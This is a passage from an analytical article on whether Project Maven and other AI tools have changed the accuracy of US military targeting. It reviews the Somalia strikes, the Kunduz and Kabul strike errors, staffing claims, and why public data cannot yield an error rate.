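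Maven may still have contributed, because it was meant partly to find more targets, which can lead to more strikes. Its integration lead, Colin Carroll, described Somalia to Katrina Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. Comparing strikes from March to December 2017, when the looser rules applied but Maven had not arrived, with later strikes would help test whether Maven contributed, but nine months may contain too few strikes for a clear answer.

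Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they cannot show that Maven increased harm either. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept itself acknowledges other causes and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample of cases. Palantir replied that superior technology is critical to protecting civilians, but gave no figures.

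### Kunduz and Kabul

People made two of the best-documented American targeting mistakes of the past decade or so. In one of them, on 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military published a redacted version of its investigation in 2016.

The crew meant to attack a building that the Taliban had seized, about 400 metres away. They had taken off in a hurry without a normal briefing or the list of protected sites, and a communications failure kept them from receiving the list in flight. They believed someone had fired a missile at them, so they moved further away, which made their targeting system less precise. When they entered the right coordinates, the system pointed to an open field. They then looked for a large building that matched the verbal description and chose the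 hospital.

The gunship later returned to its original orbit, and the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept to the building they had already chosen. A minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed the match.

The investigators blamed human error, made worse by equipment and procedural failures, and said that fatigue and the pace of operations had contributed. The American special forces who requested the strike had been fighting for almost five days. The case is therefore a closer example than the Vincennes of people under combat stress overriding a machine that was right. But the machine had just been wrong, so the crew had a reason to distrust it. They needed a prompt to check again once the aircraft had moved.

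The military disciplined 16 people and concluded that the strike wasn't a war crime because it was unintentional. Médecins Sans Frontières said the military couldn't investigate itself impartially and asked for an independent inquiry.

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and commanders expected another attack. They had intelligence that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. Drone operators followed Ahmadi's Corolla for about eight hours and interpreted his ordinary errands as preparations for a bombing. They probably mistook water containers for explosives.

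The military at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake in September after journalists had identified the victims. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and in November 2021 reported errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. He found no violation of the law. A child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, though Said thought viewers could easily miss the child unless they were looking for one.

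The eight hours spent on one target seem to have made the strike team more certain of its mistake. Said recommended that someone outside the team challenge its conclusions. An image detector might have marked the child, but nobody has published a test of that. Said didn't mention AI in his public account, so the mistake appears to have been human, though Maven had been in service for more than three years by then.

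In Kunduz and Kabul, people under stress made the kind of mistake that critics fear from AI. Both cases became known because they went so badly wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how much more or less often people make such mistakes than AI does.

### Twenty people for two thousand

The claim that AI improves targeting often rests on how few people it needs. Probasco reported that the 18th Airborne Corps's cell of about 20 people had matched the 2,000 people used in 2003. Admiral Whitworth said the cell had outperformed them, according to Airwars. He also described 1,000 targeting decisions an hour as something Maven could already do, but Probasco presented that rate as a goal.

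These claims are about speed and staffing, and neither includes a count of wrong targets. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, was more exact when she told Bloomberg in 2024 that "the benefit that you get from algorithms is speed."

Taken literally, the comparison means that each person handles 100 times as many targets. If properly vetting one target takes four hours of human work, vetting 1,000 takes 4,000 hours. A staff of 2,000 could finish in two hours, but 20 people would need almost 17 days of 12-hour shifts. The smaller team can match the larger one's pace only if software does nearly all the vetting or nobody does it.

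The larger staff was not necessarily more careful. Many of the 2,000 probably spent their time copying data between systems, a task that catches few mistakes and that software does better. A useful comparison would need the hours spent checking each target in 2003 and now, which no one has published.

### Why the cases don't give an error rate

An error rate is the number of wrong strikes divided by the total number of strikes. To compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, an investigator would need both numbers for each group, but none of these four figures is public.

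Armed forces seldom publish lists of correctly struck targets, because the lists would reveal their sources and methods. Maven reportedly helped to strike 13,000 targets in Iran. If the Minab strike were the only mistake among them, the error rate would be below 0.01%. If another 130 mistakes went undiscovered, it would be about 1%. Both figures are compatible with what the public knows.

The military often can't or won't say whether AI was involved. In February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Moore said at the time that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that the military had used it in targeting him, then said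 there was "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those Moore had described. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target.

Even when information about AI's role in an attack comes out, it may take years. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from Manson's book. Shabibi writes that the attack killed two farm labourers and maimed a third man, Barakat, whose claim the US military rejected. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but a record that simply listed the detection as a success would not show whether the men in it were a threat.

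Official counts of civilian deaths are often too low. After an April 2018 strike near El Buur, US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, announced that no civilians had died. A year later, it admitted killing a woman and a child, according to The Intercept (2019). The Intercept later reported that Pentagon investigators found the unit had followed standard procedures. In early 2020, the command still maintained that these were its only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes and raids. But The Intercept (2020) obtained internal command documents that listed reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019 alone.

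Outside counts have weaknesses too. The Nation describes an Amnesty International investigation that found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes. But investigators start with strikes that people have complained about, so those five aren't representative of the rest. Airwars relies partly on local reports, and al-Shabaab has an interest in exaggerating civilian deaths. Official data are also scarcer, because Africa Command stopped publishing its casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

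Undercounting can even make the safer method look more dangerous. Suppose that 2% of strikes with AI and 3% of strikes without it hit the wrong target. If journalists, who are especially interested in AI, uncover half of the mistakes made with it but only a quarter of those made without it, the apparent error rates will be 1% with AI and 0.75% without it.

The known cases are also nearly all false alarms, because a wrongly bombed school leaves witnesses and photographs, while a failure to spot a launcher seldom becomes public. If AI mainly helped forces overlook fewer real targets, the public record would contain almost no evidence of it.

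The armed forces could collect better evidence themselves. They would have to log which software contributed to each target, what it recommended and how long people spent checking, then investigate a random sample of strikes, including ones that seemed to go well. They would need to establish what happened in roughly 3,800 strikes with AI support and 3,800 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 3%. They would also have to compare similar strikes, since hitting a fixed building chosen days in advance carries different risks from hitting a moving car in a crowded city, whether a person or software identifies the target.
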